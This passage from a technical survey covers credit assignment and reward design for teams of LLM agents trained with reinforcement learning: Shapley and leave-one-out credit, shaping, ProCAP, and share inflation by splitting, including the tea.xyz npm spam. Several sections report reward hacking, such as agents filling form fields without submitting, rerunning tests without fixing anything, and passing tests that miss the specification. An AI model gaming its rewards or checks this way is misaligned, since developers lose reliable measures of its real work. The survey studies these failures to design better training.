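If one of four rollouts answers a question correctly, a subagent's advantage before weighting is:

| Label | In the correct rollout | In an incorrect rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1.73 | 0 |
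| Neutral | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Harmful | 0 | −0.58 |

The labels can remove an update but cannot reverse or enlarge one. This makes the method fairly tolerant of a bad judge, since a wrong label can at worst make the subagent miss an update it should have received. However, it also makes the signal weak. About 59% of reports from the trained team were neutral and would still carry the shared team credit.

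Training with the labels raised accuracy on BrowseComp by 2.49 points over training with shared credit. The share of reports that the judge rated helpful rose by about ten points, to 31.52%, and the harmful share fell from 13.84% to 9.87%. The longest chain of steps that had to run one after another shrank from 323 to 244 per question, although the reward had no term for length. The same judge supplied the labels during training, so the rise in helpful reports is weaker evidence than the higher accuracy and shorter chains.

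BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the gain over shared credit is about 31 questions. The gain over the team before reinforcement learning is 12 or 13 questions, which chance could explain. The LEAD-RL run also recorded 60 updates and the shared-credit run 34, although Wu and colleagues chose both checkpoints using the same validation questions. The evidence that LEAD-RL shortens searches is stronger than the evidence that it improves answers. At update 30, the two runs had nearly identical accuracy on their training questions (55.19% and 55.06%), but LEAD-RL needed 132 sequential steps and shared credit needed 226.

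### When the run fails

A failed run has no reward for a Shapley division to share out, but its advantage can still be negative if other rollouts of the same task succeeded. The trainer has to distribute this penalty.

Each method leaves part of that problem unsolved. SHARP blames a worker more if the team would have succeeded without it, but it can't reward a good location in a run that a bad patch ruined. LEAD-RL cancels the penalty for the good location without rewarding it. COLLATOR identifies a bad field when an edited plan succeeds where the original failed. If both plans fail, they differ only in cost, so the update favors the cheaper field with no evidence that it works. Wu and Lu's nested comparison can penalize a decomposition under which every plan fails, but only if another decomposition succeeded.

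Tasks on which every rollout fails are harder still. When SHARP's masked runs also fail, its rewards differ only in the tool-reward term. Suppose that this term is 0.10 for seven of eight failed rollouts and 0.05 for the other, because half of the worker's calls were invalid. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65, so a term that should count for little determines the whole update.

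Wu and Lu met the same difficulty on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark that their workers almost never passed. For training, they replaced pass or fail with a score based on how many of the trip's constraints the plan satisfied, but they kept the strict test for evaluation. This makes failed runs useful for training, but only where a checker can measure partial success.

Yang and colleagues, in their proposal of November 2025, treat successes and failures differently. After a success, each agent gets its Shapley share φ, and a judge labels each of the agent's k messages +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it furthered the agent's overall contribution. If s is a message's label and s̄ is the average label, then

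credit of a message = φ × (1/k + λ(s − s̄))

where λ, at most 0.5, sets how much the labels matter. Suppose the patch-writer has a share of 0.517 and sends three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1. With λ at 0.2, they get 0.276, 0.172 and 0.069, which add up to the original share.

After a run fails, a judge looks for the first point where it went off track. The judge uses a binary search, checking the middle of the run and then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, so 64 turns take about six checks. The trainer pairs the faulty message with a better one, which could come from a person, another model or a similar successful run. Preference training then raises the probability of the better message relative to the faulty one. Later messages in which the agent tried to repair the damage can still earn credit, whereas some methods reject everything after the first error.

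Binary search can miss the first mistake in a run if that mistake is later repaired. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at turn 10, another agent corrects it at turn 20, and a second mistake at turn 40 ruins the run. The run is on track when checked at turn 32, so the search moves to the second half and stops at turn 40. The mistake at turn 40 is more useful to correct, but the method is meant to find the first one, at turn 10.

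The proposal also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. On the Who&When benchmark, the best method named the faulty step in only 55% of runs by automatically assembled teams. At that rate, the judge would criticize the wrong message in nearly half of the training pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the Shapley shares with less computation and training models to imitate the judge. The design is reasonable, but their paper contains no experiments, so its effect on training is unknown.

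### Reruns, trained agents and gains

| Method | What the trainer reruns | Whom it trains | Gain over training without the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | The run with each worker masked in turn | Planner and workers, as one model | 3.76 points on MuSiQue, 1.75 on average over four benchmarks |
| Wu and Lu's two-stage method | Eight plans for each of eight decompositions | Planner | 2.3 points on average over eight benchmarks |
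| *COLLATOR* | At most one edited plan per rollout | Orchestrator | 0.79 to 1.24 points on three benchmarks |
| *E³-ORCH* | The rest of the task after a changed decision | Orchestrator | 3.5 to 4.2 points over independent rollouts |
| LEAD-RL | Nothing, but a judge reads every report | Main agent and subagents, as one model | 2.49 points on BrowseComp |
| Yang and colleagues' proposal | Runs with different sets of agents, after successes only | Any agent | Not tested |

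The gains come from different models and tasks, so we can't rank the methods by them. They are also small compared with what the same teams gained from ordinary outcome training. Outcome training raised the MuSiQue score of a team like SHARP's from 38.23 to 47.00, and credit then added another 3.76 points. On the three benchmarks above, outcome training raised *COLLATOR*'s scores by 6 to 12 points, and the credit for edited fields added about one more.

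An unknown part of some gains comes from extra computing. Assigning credit with SHARP nearly doubled the time per batch, and its developers didn't report how well MATPO does with twice as many rollouts. Wu and Lu's comparison controls for this better because every version had the same rollout budget.

Half of these methods train only the agent that plans the work. The tested options for training subagents as well are SHARP's masked runs and LEAD-RL's labels. Masking needs only an outcome reward, but it roughly doubles the training time and undervalues early work that later workers build on. Labels avoid the reruns and keep useful work in failed runs from being penalized, but they require a strong judge and a correct answer for every training question. Many long tasks have no such answer. Masking is a better fit for software repairs that can be tested automatically, with every subtask downstream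 of the masked one rerun.

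## Keeping subtask rewards in line with the final outcome

Training makes an agent do more of whatever raises its own reward. If subtask scores are part of that reward, the agent may learn to finish many subtasks that don't help the team. Suppose a repair team earns 1 for a working repair and 0.1 for each finished subtask. A team that finishes three useful subtasks and succeeds 90% of the time earns 1.2 on average, while a team that finishes fifteen trivial subtasks and repairs nothing earns 1.5.

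The subtask score in this example is wrong because it counts finished work whether or not it contributed anything. A developer could replace it with exact Shapley shares computed from full reruns. The measurement would then be correct, but an agent that tries to increase its share could still make the team's result worse.

### A correct share with a bad incentive

Suppose agent 2 can repair a fault by itself 60% of the time. Agent 1 can either cooperate with agent 2 or work alone. If it cooperates, it finds the fault and writes notes for agent 2. The notes repair nothing on their own, but with them the pair always succeeds. If agent 1 works alone, its own repair succeeds 60% of the time, and at least one of the two agents' attempts succeeds 90% of the time.

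| | Agent 1 cooperates | Agent 1 works independently |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both agents | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Shapley share of agent 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Leave-one-out credit of agent 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Working independently more than doubles agent 1's Shapley share, even though the team's success rate falls from 1.0 to 0.9. With two agents, the share is

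φ₁ = ½ v(1) + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

By working independently, agent 1 raises v(1) from 0 to 0.6, which adds 0.3 to its share. The team's loss of 0.1 reduces that share by only 0.05. Both shares satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, but the axioms apply to one table of coalition values at a time, so they don't prevent an agent from gaining when its own behavior changes the table.

The problem can be worse in larger teams. With ten agents, an agent's marginal contribution to the full team gets only a tenth of the weight in its share. The rest goes to its contributions to smaller groups that never work alone in practice, so the agent may increase its share by becoming more useful to those groups and less useful to the real team.

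Adding the outcome reward helps if the share has a small enough weight. With a reward of outcome + w × share, agent 1 earns 1.0 + 0.2w by cooperating and 0.9 + 0.45w by working independently. Cooperating earns the higher reward only when w is below 0.4. A trainer doesn't usually know this threshold, because it depends on what the agent could have done differently.

### Why leave-one-out credit points the right way

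When agent 1 stops cooperating, its leave-one-out credit falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the same amount as the team's success rate falls. The credit is the team's success rate, v(1, 2), minus v(2), the rate agent 2 achieves without agent 1. Agent 1 can't change v(2), so it can raise its credit only by improving the team's result.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, give the general rule. If z is the list of all agents' actions, G(z) is the team's result and z₋ᵢ is the list without agent i's action, they define a difference reward as

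Uᵢ = G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ)

The subtracted term D can be any function of the other agents' actions. When agent i changes its action, D stays the same, so Uᵢ rises or falls by the same amount as G. Tumer and Wolpert call such a reward "factored".

One version calculates D by replacing agent i's action with a fixed one. Any fixed action preserves the alignment, so choosing between deleting a subtask and substituting a default changes the size of the credit but not which actions it favors. Another version subtracts the average result over the agent's own possible actions, much as C3 compares a message with fresh attempts.

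A shared outcome reward is also aligned, since its D is zero, but subtracting something can reduce noise. Under a shared reward, each agent's score also depends on the other agents' actions, and this problem gets worse as the team grows. Tumer and Wolpert tested the rewards on a problem where 100 agents each decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in an average, so that the devices' errors would cancel. Agents with the shared reward struggled to learn. Those whose reward subtracted the average over their own actions did best, ahead of a greedy search, and their lead over the search grew to as much as a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices. But each agent made a simple yes-or-no choice at the same time as the others, which is much easier than a long software repair.

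Subagents usually read each other's work, which can put their rewards out of line with the final outcome. SHARP masks a report but keeps the work that other agents based on it, so a locator can get zero credit whether its report is good or bad. The credit then doesn't encourage accuracy, although SHARP's shared outcome term still does. The trainer has to rerun everything downstream of the removed work so that the subtracted term doesn't depend on that work.

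Even with a full rerun, leave-one-out credit on average favors the same actions as the shared outcome reward. It speeds up learning only if the two runs share enough randomness for the noise to cancel.

### Shaping rewards that cancel over a run

Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards along the way so that it learns faster. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe how this can go wrong with a simulated bicycle. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the trainer adds 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. The slides quote a 1998 experiment in which the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point, because its trainers rewarded it for driving toward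 the goal and didn't penalize it for driving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. It is often 1 for tasks with a definite end. The agent then gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. In this invented example from a software repair, the starting potential is 0:

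| Event | Potential afterwards | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the fault | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| It writes a patch | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| It deletes the patch | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| It writes the patch again | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| The run ends | 0 | −0.7 |
| Total | | 0 |

Each intermediate potential is added to the total once and subtracted once, so only the potentials at the start and the end remain. The end potential must be the same however the run went, and it is usually set to zero. If the trainer left it at 0.7 in this example, the agent would keep 0.7 for writing a patch that doesn't work.

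All runs from the same start receive the same total added reward, so the best behavior with the added rewards is also the best without them. Ng and colleagues proved this, and also that no other form of shaping preserves the best behavior in every environment. The guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate. A bad potential can slow learning, but the agent still can't gain by repeating a useless loop.

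A good potential helps because the agent gets feedback sooner. The ideal choice is the state value, which would make the added reward for finding the fault equal to the resulting change in the chance of success. Subtask progress can serve as a rough estimate. In one of the experiments on Klassen's slides, an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. With n of these five subgoals completed and an estimated t steps for the whole route, the potential was

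Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5)t / 5

so each completed subgoal raised it by a fifth of the estimated cost.

Shaping has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it changes every rollout's total by the same constant, which disappears when the trainer subtracts the group mean. It can help only if the trainer gives separate credit to each step. Shaping also can't remove agent 1's incentive to stop cooperating, because in a game with several learners, potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, including the bad ones that come from misaligned shares.

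### How practical changes break the guarantee

*SWE-MILE* (2026) uses changes in potential to reward software agents for milestones, such as opening a relevant file or repairing a failing test. According to the paper, these rewards naturally prevent reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Unaltered potentials do prevent an agent from raising its score by repeating a loop of actions, but the method changes the potentials in two ways.

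*SWE-MILE* limits large changes in test results, with different limits for gains and losses, so a loss and an equal gain may not cancel. If the limits are 5 tests for a gain and 2 for a loss, an agent that breaks five tests in one step and repairs them in the next would lose 2 and then gain 5, for a net gain of 3. With the limits reversed, it would have a net loss of 3.

The method also gives earlier steps a fraction λ of the credit for later milestones. If λ is 0.5 and there is no discounting, a step that breaks a test gets −1 for the damage and +0.5 for the later repair. The step that repairs the test gets +1, so the two steps together get +0.5 even though the test is back in its original state. Passing credit back to the search that made a repair possible is sensible, but the trainer would need to subtract the same amount from the later step so that breaking and repairing a test earns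 no net reward.

Normalization can be more dangerous. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents with an extra reward for predicting what they would see next. The potential was the accuracy of the prediction, and the trainer added 0.1 times its change at each step. Over one attempt at a task, these additions could total at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing a household task in ALFWorld. Even so, of the eleven training runs that kept both this reward and GRPO's usual normalization, those in an artificial environment stalled and the rest collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to stay in situations where nothing surprising happened, so their predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to about zero.

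Wang traces the collapse to groups in which every rollout fails. If C is the shared reward for failing, sᵢ is the accumulated prediction score of rollout i and λ is its weight, the reward is C + λsᵢ. Ignoring a small penalty for invalid actions, the advantage is

[λsᵢ − mean of λs] / (standard deviation of λs) = (sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The weight λ cancels, so reducing it doesn't weaken the agent's incentive. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to collapse, with final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. Wang's implementation also normalized the rewards of individual steps, so having the added rewards cancel over a full run didn't prevent the collapse.

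When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did as well as without the extra reward. But no version of the extra reward in ALFWorld or WebShop measurably beat its own baseline. The experiment is strong evidence that giving a subtask reward a small weight doesn't make it safe under GRPO. It doesn't rule out useful shaping, because predicting the next observation isn't the same as making progress, and Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover a potential that depends on the agent's own predictions.

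### The temporary rewards in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's developers had a practical reason to reward something besides the outcome. An untrained orchestrator tends to do all the work itself, and then it never discovers whether delegation would help. The report *Kimi K2.5* calls this "serial collapse". The developers used the following reward for the orchestrator while keeping the subagents frozen:

reward = λ₁ × launching reward + λ₂ × finish rate + task outcome

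The launching reward encourages the orchestrator to create subagents. The developers expected it to cause "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator launches many subagents without dividing the task usefully. To discourage this, they added the finish rate, which rewards completed subtasks. Over the course of training, they reduced the weights on both rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, leaving only the task outcome.

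The finish rate discourages impossible subtasks better than it discourages pointless ones, because an orchestrator can raise it by assigning easy subtasks. Suppose a single agent succeeds at a task 50% of the time. Launching ten needless subagents lowers the success rate to 45%, but the orchestrator gets the full score of 1 for both launching and finishing. Its average reward is then 0.45 + λ₁ + λ₂, compared with 0.5 for a single agent, so it gets a higher reward by launching the needless subagents until λ₁ + λ₂ drops below 0.05.

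Once the extra rewards are gone, the outcome reward favors the single agent again, but the orchestrator can learn this only if some of its attempts still use few or no subagents. If it launches ten subagents every time, comparing attempts within the group cannot show that using fewer would earn a higher reward.

The developers also gave the orchestrator a reason to work in parallel without paying it to launch subagents. They chose tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time within the allowed number of steps, and they counted only critical steps:

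critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent in that stage)

If three subagents take 12, 10 and 8 steps after one orchestrator step, the stage counts as 13 steps. Adding a fourth subagent that takes two steps leaves the count at 13, while splitting the 12-step job evenly between two subagents reduces it to 11. Counting steps this way rewards a good division of work through the final outcome, since the team can finish tasks that would otherwise run out of steps. But it doesn't penalize useless subagents that finish quickly.

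In *Kimi K2.5*, training accuracy and the number of parallel subagents both rise steadily. On searches for many items, the trained team of agents scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These results show that the team is useful, but they don't separate the effect of the temporary rewards from that of the tasks and the step limit.

*SwarmBench* gives some reason to think that Kimi K2.5 still launches more subagents than it needs. Kimi K2.5 had the highest average number of subagents running at once, but its efficiency gain was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest efficiency gain with a moderate number. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that the reward for launching subagents caused any excess.

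A trainer who copies Moonshot's scheme with GRPO may get no protection from gradually reducing the launching reward until its weight reaches zero. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so when every rollout in a group fails, a launching reward of 0.001 can have the same effect as one of 0.1. One of Wang's runs collapsed while the weight was still falling, at about 0.07. Only a schedule that withdrew the reward early, while success was still improving, avoided the collapse.

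Wu and colleagues didn't need a reward for delegation in LEAD-RL, because their model already delegated work before reinforcement learning began. If a trainer has suitable examples, teaching delegation from them is a good alternative to rewarding it.

### Agents that exploit step rewards

Agents can exploit rewards for individual steps without completing the whole task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training, describes a web agent that was rewarded for separate steps and learned to keep filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) warns that agents operating phone apps can exploit the biases of whatever model scores their steps, so it uses milestones that a program can verify instead.

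A judge that rewards good working habits can also be gamed. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that software agents rewarded for repeatedly fixing and retesting their code can run the same test command several times without fixing anything. It adds a program that checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks. Each violation subtracts 1 from the reward, and a clean step adds 0. The agent therefore can't collect points from this check by taking more steps, although it can still look for tricks that the program doesn't check for.

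Gating a reward means applying it only if the run succeeds, as Wu and Lu do with their penalty for worker calls. This prevents an agent from making up for a failed task with good scores on other measures.

Gating subtask rewards on final success doesn't remove every bad incentive. Suppose a team earns 1 for succeeding, plus an extra 0.2 if it also finished a certain subtask. A plan that skips the subtask and succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.9 on average. A plan that includes it and succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the team is rewarded for choosing the less reliable plan. To prevent this, the extra reward has to be small compared with the difference in success rates between plans.

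A strict gate also leaves nothing to learn from when every run fails. *What Broke & Why* therefore recommends treating three kinds of reward differently. Penalties for unsafe or badly formed actions apply to every run. Rewards for progress also apply to failed runs, but a program must confirm the progress by checking the state of the environment, not the text of the agent's actions. Rewards for things like efficiency depend on success, loosely at first and strictly once the model succeeds some of the time. The advice is sensible, but a confirmed step can still be irrelevant to the task.

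### ProCAP's separation of progress and compliance

A single step can be both productive and harmful. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to remove a song from every playlist. It removes the song from one playlist but overlooks another that it has already seen. A single score for the step would hide either the progress or the mistake.

ProCAP uses a frozen language model to judge three things about each turn. Progress is a lasting contribution beyond where the turn began. Adaptation is the correct use of information the agent already has. Compliance is respect for the task's requirements and limits. A separate program looks for errors and repeated failures. If p is the progress value and a the adaptation value, the combined score is

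u = max(p, a, 0) + min(p, a, 0)

A turn gets +0.5 for progress, +0.3 for good adaptation, and −0.6 for a serious error in either. Its reward is the sum of the largest positive and the largest negative value, which avoids counting one good action twice. The playlist turn gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

Complying with requirements adds nothing to a turn's score, but violations limit it. A turn that misses a minor requirement can score at most −0.2, and one that violates a core requirement always scores −0.9. A turn that repairs a fault by editing a file the user said not to touch would therefore score −0.9, however much progress it made.

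ProCAP then subtracts the group's average turn score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. The table assumes eight rollouts and an average turn score of 0.3:

| Turn | Successful run, when half succeed | Failed run, when half succeed | Any run, when all have the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes progress (+0.5) | +1.14 | −0.74 | +0.20 |
| Neutral (0) | +0.64 | −1.24 | −0.30 |
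| Violates a core requirement (−0.9) | −0.26 | −2.14 | −1.20 |

When some runs succeed and others fail, the outcome strongly influences each update, and the turn scores mostly adjust its size. When all eight runs have the same outcome, the turn scores are the only signal. ProCAP doesn't divide these scores by their standard deviation, so tiny differences between turns stay tiny, unlike in Wang's experiments. It also averages over the tokens in a run, so an agent can't accumulate unlimited reward by taking more turns.

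Zhong and colleagues trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to use apps and carry out office and technical tasks. They compared ProCAP with GRPO and with two methods that credit individual turns. G2PO bases a turn's credit on the later success of runs that passed through the same state, and TRIAGE uses a judge to give each turn a single label.

| Method | Average score, 4B | Average score, 9B |
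|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.9 | 44.2 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 46.3 | 55.2 |
| G2PO | 40.5 | 53.7 |
| TRIAGE | 44.5 | 59.7 |
| ProCAP | 50.4 | 65.1 |

The gains were largest where missing one requirement could cause the whole attempt to fail. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, a scenario counts as complete only if the agent succeeds at every task in it. The larger model completed 59.0% of scenarios with ProCAP, compared with 42.6% with GRPO. The smaller model completed 37.9% with ProCAP and 29.7% with GRPO.

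But separating progress from compliance doesn't guarantee a gain. When the judge was also given the next five turns, the smaller model completed only 29.2% of scenarios, slightly below GRPO. The labels and limits were the same, so the benefit depended heavily on what the judge was given. The judge agreed with labels from another AI system on 74.2% of turns. ProCAP doesn't test whether a turn changed the outcome. It keeps the judge's local progress scores separate from the outcome reward, but an agent can still earn progress scores for good work on the wrong problem.

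### The case for rewarding only the outcome

When the whole team shares only an outcome reward, an agent gains from a subtask only if it improves the final result, and there are no step scores to exploit. The comparisons also give this approach some support. Outcome-only GRPO beat both competing step-credit methods in Zhong and colleagues' tests with the smaller model, and none of the extra rewards improved on the baseline in Wang's experiments. A developer should therefore have evidence that a subtask reward helps before adding one.

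The strongest reply is that long tasks provide too little training signal. If a team succeeds at a task 10% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group fail 43% of the time, and GRPO gets no signal from those groups. At a 1% success rate, this happens 92% of the time. Even when one rollout succeeds, GRPO spreads the credit equally over every turn, so the signal for each turn weakens as runs get longer.

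Outcome rewards can also be wrong. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that rewarding only the end of a long task leaves it vulnerable to reward hacking. For instance, an agent may call a search tool but then guess the answer. The survey recommends checking individual tool calls, which would catch some of this behavior but would also create new scores for agents to exploit.

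*SpecBench* (2026) found that coding agents' programs can pass their tests without meeting the specification. The average gap between the two grew with the size of the program. For tasks of more than 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 percentage points in the worst cases. More capable models had smaller gaps, but still had them. Leave-one-out credit and Shapley shares don't solve this, because they use the same outcome reward. If a subagent makes a faulty program pass the tests, both methods will give it credit.

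Whether a subtask reward is needed therefore depends mainly on how often the team succeeds and how noisy the outcome is. If a task is too hard for any rollout to succeed, a trainer can often start with easier versions of it. These give the agent some successes to learn from, without adding a reward that it could pursue instead of the final outcome.

### Choosing among the options

1. Use the outcome reward alone if rollouts of the same task regularly include both successes and failures, the runs are short enough to learn from, and the final check is reliable. This is the best starting point and the baseline for everything else.
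2. Add gated subtask rewards if the team already succeeds some of the time but wastes effort or breaks rules. Keep them small compared with the outcome, and apply penalties for unsafe actions to every run. A strict gate is a poor choice for a team that almost always fails.
3. Use phased-out rewards if the agents never try a useful behavior, such as delegation, and there are no good examples to teach it. Stop them as soon as the behavior is common enough for the outcome reward to judge it, and don't let normalization enlarge them in groups where every rollout fails.
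4. Use potential-based shaping if a program can measure progress from the state of the environment and the trainer gives separate credit to each step. Set the potential to zero at the end, and avoid limits or extra terms that stop the additions from canceling. Loops that go nowhere then earn nothing, even if the measure of progress is rough.
5. Use leave-one-out credit if several agents share a noisy outcome and the trainer can afford to rerun everything downstream of each removed contribution. It is a better training signal than a Shapley share when agents can choose between helping the team and working alone. When either of two agents is enough for success, combine it with the shared outcome reward, because both would otherwise get zero.

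## How contributors inflate their shares

The Shapley value divides credit among the contributions on a list, so a contributor can change its share by changing the list. Suppose a result needs work from both A and B, so each gets 1/2. If A submits the same work as two parts, and the result needs both parts as well as B's work, each of the three contributions gets 1/3 and A's total rises to 2/3.

Splitting can also backfire. If either A or B is enough for the result, each again gets 1/2. But if A's work comes in two parts that are useless separately, A earns credit only in orders where both parts join before B. That happens in two of the six orders, so A's total falls to 1/3. Here A would do better to submit a complete copy of its work under a second name:

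| | A undivided | A in two parts, both necessary | A and a full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result needs A and B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Either A or B is enough | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the fault-repair team, the patch-writer's Shapley share is 0.517 out of a total of 0.9. If it split the patch into two subtasks, such as editing the code and saving the edited file, each useless without the other, its combined share would rise to 0.633. The locator's share would fall from 0.267 to 0.183 and the test-writer's from 0.117 to 0.083, even though their work had not changed.

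Burnat and Davidson (2026) show in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that if a result needs n contributions and the owner of one splits it into k necessary parts, that owner's share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). With two contributors, two parts earn 2/3, three earn 3/4 and four earn 4/5. Each further part adds less than the one before, so a charge for each extra part limits the splitting. If the charge is 0.06, a third part is still worth adding because it adds 0.083 to the share, but a fourth is not because it adds only 0.05.

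Leave-one-out credit is even easier to inflate by splitting. When the result needs both A and B, A's credit is 1. Splitting A in two raises its total to 2, because removing either part loses the whole result. To prevent this, the trainer has to remove all of an agent's work at once. The Banzhaf value resists splitting, since two parts get 1/4 each, which adds up to the same 1/2 that A had before, and three parts get only 3/8 between them. But Banzhaf values don't add up to the full result, and if a funder scales them up to pay out everything, splitting A in two again gives it 2/3.

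### What no rule can prevent

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by appearing under several names. Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005), in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, proved that no false-name-proof rule can both distribute the full value and treat identical players equally. In their proof, A and B are both necessary, so a rule that meets the last two conditions must give each of them 1/2. If A appears under two names and all three names are necessary, the rule must give each name 1/3, which raises A's total to 2/3. Burnat and Davidson's impossibility theorem is narrower because it covers only exact Shapley shares.

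Preventing splitting can also encourage contributors to merge. In the glove game, where one patch-writer needs either of two interchangeable test-writers, each test-writer gets 1/6. If the two pose as a single agent, they get 1/2 together instead of 1/3. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, proved that no rule that ignores players' names can prevent both profitable splitting and profitable merging, even when a player's contribution never shrinks as the group grows. In one of their examples, groups of one, two, three and four equal players are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9. Each player's Shapley share is 2.25, but two who merge get 4.67 together instead of 4.5.

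It can be hard to predict whether a split will pay. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, consider three members with two votes each, one of whom divides into two members with one vote each. That member's Shapley share changes as follows:

| Votes required to pass | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
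| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Aziz and colleagues proved that a member who splits in two can at most double their share in such games, and that checking whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large game. This difficulty is weak protection, because fast methods exist when the numbers of votes are moderate. A learning agent also doesn't have to solve the general problem, since it can try splits and keep those that increase its share.

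*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) proves that, except in games with two players, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets five conditions, two of which rule out profitable manipulation by groups. This is compatible with the apparently opposite conclusion above because the theorem concerns players who misrepresent the game while the list of players stays fixed.

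Burnat and Davidson measured the effect of false names in a simulated market with eight owners of training data. An owner who spread its data over three accounts raised its total Shapley payment by 60%, and adding duplicates raised it by 74%. Grouping near-identical examples and computing shares for the groups removed the gain from duplicates, but it did not reduce the gain from dividing different examples among accounts. Only knowing who owned each account prevented that gain. When the similarity test was too loose, it grouped different owners' data together and increased the gain from splitting to 84%.

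A developer who runs a team of agents has this information because the logs record which agent did what, but an open network where anyone can create an account for free usually lacks it.

### The tea.xyz spam

The largest real case involves tea.xyz, a protocol that promised to pay open-source developers in its own cryptocurrency. According to DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam*, the idea came from Max Howell, who created the package manager Homebrew. Developers join by registering a package and adding a file named tea.yaml, which links the package to a digital wallet. The protocol distributes tokens daily in proportion to a score called teaRank.

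The exact formula isn't public. *Spilling the Tea* (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025) reports that it uses a logarithmic scale and depends largely on how many other packages rely on the registered one, directly or indirectly. Anyone could therefore raise a package's score by publishing empty packages that listed it as a dependency.

With a logarithmic scale, each extra dependent adds less to a package's score, but spammers can get around this by registering many packages. If the score were the base-10 logarithm of the number of dependents, one package with 1,000 dependents would score 3. A thousand packages that all depended on each other would score about 3 each, or about 3,000 in total.

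In April 2024, Sonatype, a software security company, reported that one developer had published 13,995 spam packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Each depended on several others by the same developer. A second developer had published over 1,000 more, bringing the total to about 15,000.

Phylum's *The Great npm Garbage Patch* (2024) examined a wider period. At the start of 2024, the company's system took in about 1,500 npm packages on a normal working day, but on April 8 it took in more than 48,000. Over six months, 890,000 packages appeared on npm for the first time. Phylum checked a random sample of 900 and estimated that 69% to 75% of the new packages, or at least 613,000, were tea spam.

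Wyss and colleagues later analyzed a March 2025 copy of the whole registry. They classed 98.6% of the 50,953 packages registered for tokens as likely spam, and found that only seven of the registered packages were highly popular. Including packages that merely depended on others, they counted 207,101 likely spam packages, a third of Phylum's estimate. Their filter flagged packages created since 2024 that had at most 350 weekly downloads and either a tea.yaml file or a link to other spam. It could also flag a genuine new package that hardly anyone used yet, so 98.6% may be somewhat too high. The total number of spam packages is much less certain.

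Between October 24 and November 12, 2025, Amazon's researchers identified over 150,000 malicious packages linked to a token farming campaign (AWS, *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*). Many contained minimal or copied code and had circular dependencies. The Hacker News (2025) describes a script that published a new package every 7 to 10 seconds, or about 17,000 a day. At that rate, one copy of the script could publish 150,000 packages in about nine days.

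Amazon called the packages malicious but found no overtly malicious code in them. The security company Socket considers them harmless to developers but says they clutter dependency graphs and make real malware harder to detect. The clutter also affects funders who use those graphs to assign credit, including funders with no connection to tea.

The protocol's developers did respond. In February 2024 they announced measures against misuse, including a verification process. Wyss and colleagues describe two defenses in the scoring:

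- The protocol limits how much influence a package can pass to its dependencies and divides that amount equally among them. The owner of a popular package can still list worthless packages as dependencies, but adding more of them only divides the same amount into smaller pieces.
- The protocol monitors how quickly the tree of packages that depend on a registered package grows. A sudden burst could reveal spam, but Wyss and colleagues point out that a patient spammer could publish at a natural-looking pace.

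It isn't clear how much money the spammers earned, if any. The developer with 13,995 packages told Sonatype that he had earned nothing, and the protocol was still in a test phase in March 2025. The prospect of payment was enough to attract the spam, and npm had to store the packages whether or not tea paid for them. Better scoring might protect the token budget without stopping people from publishing spam.

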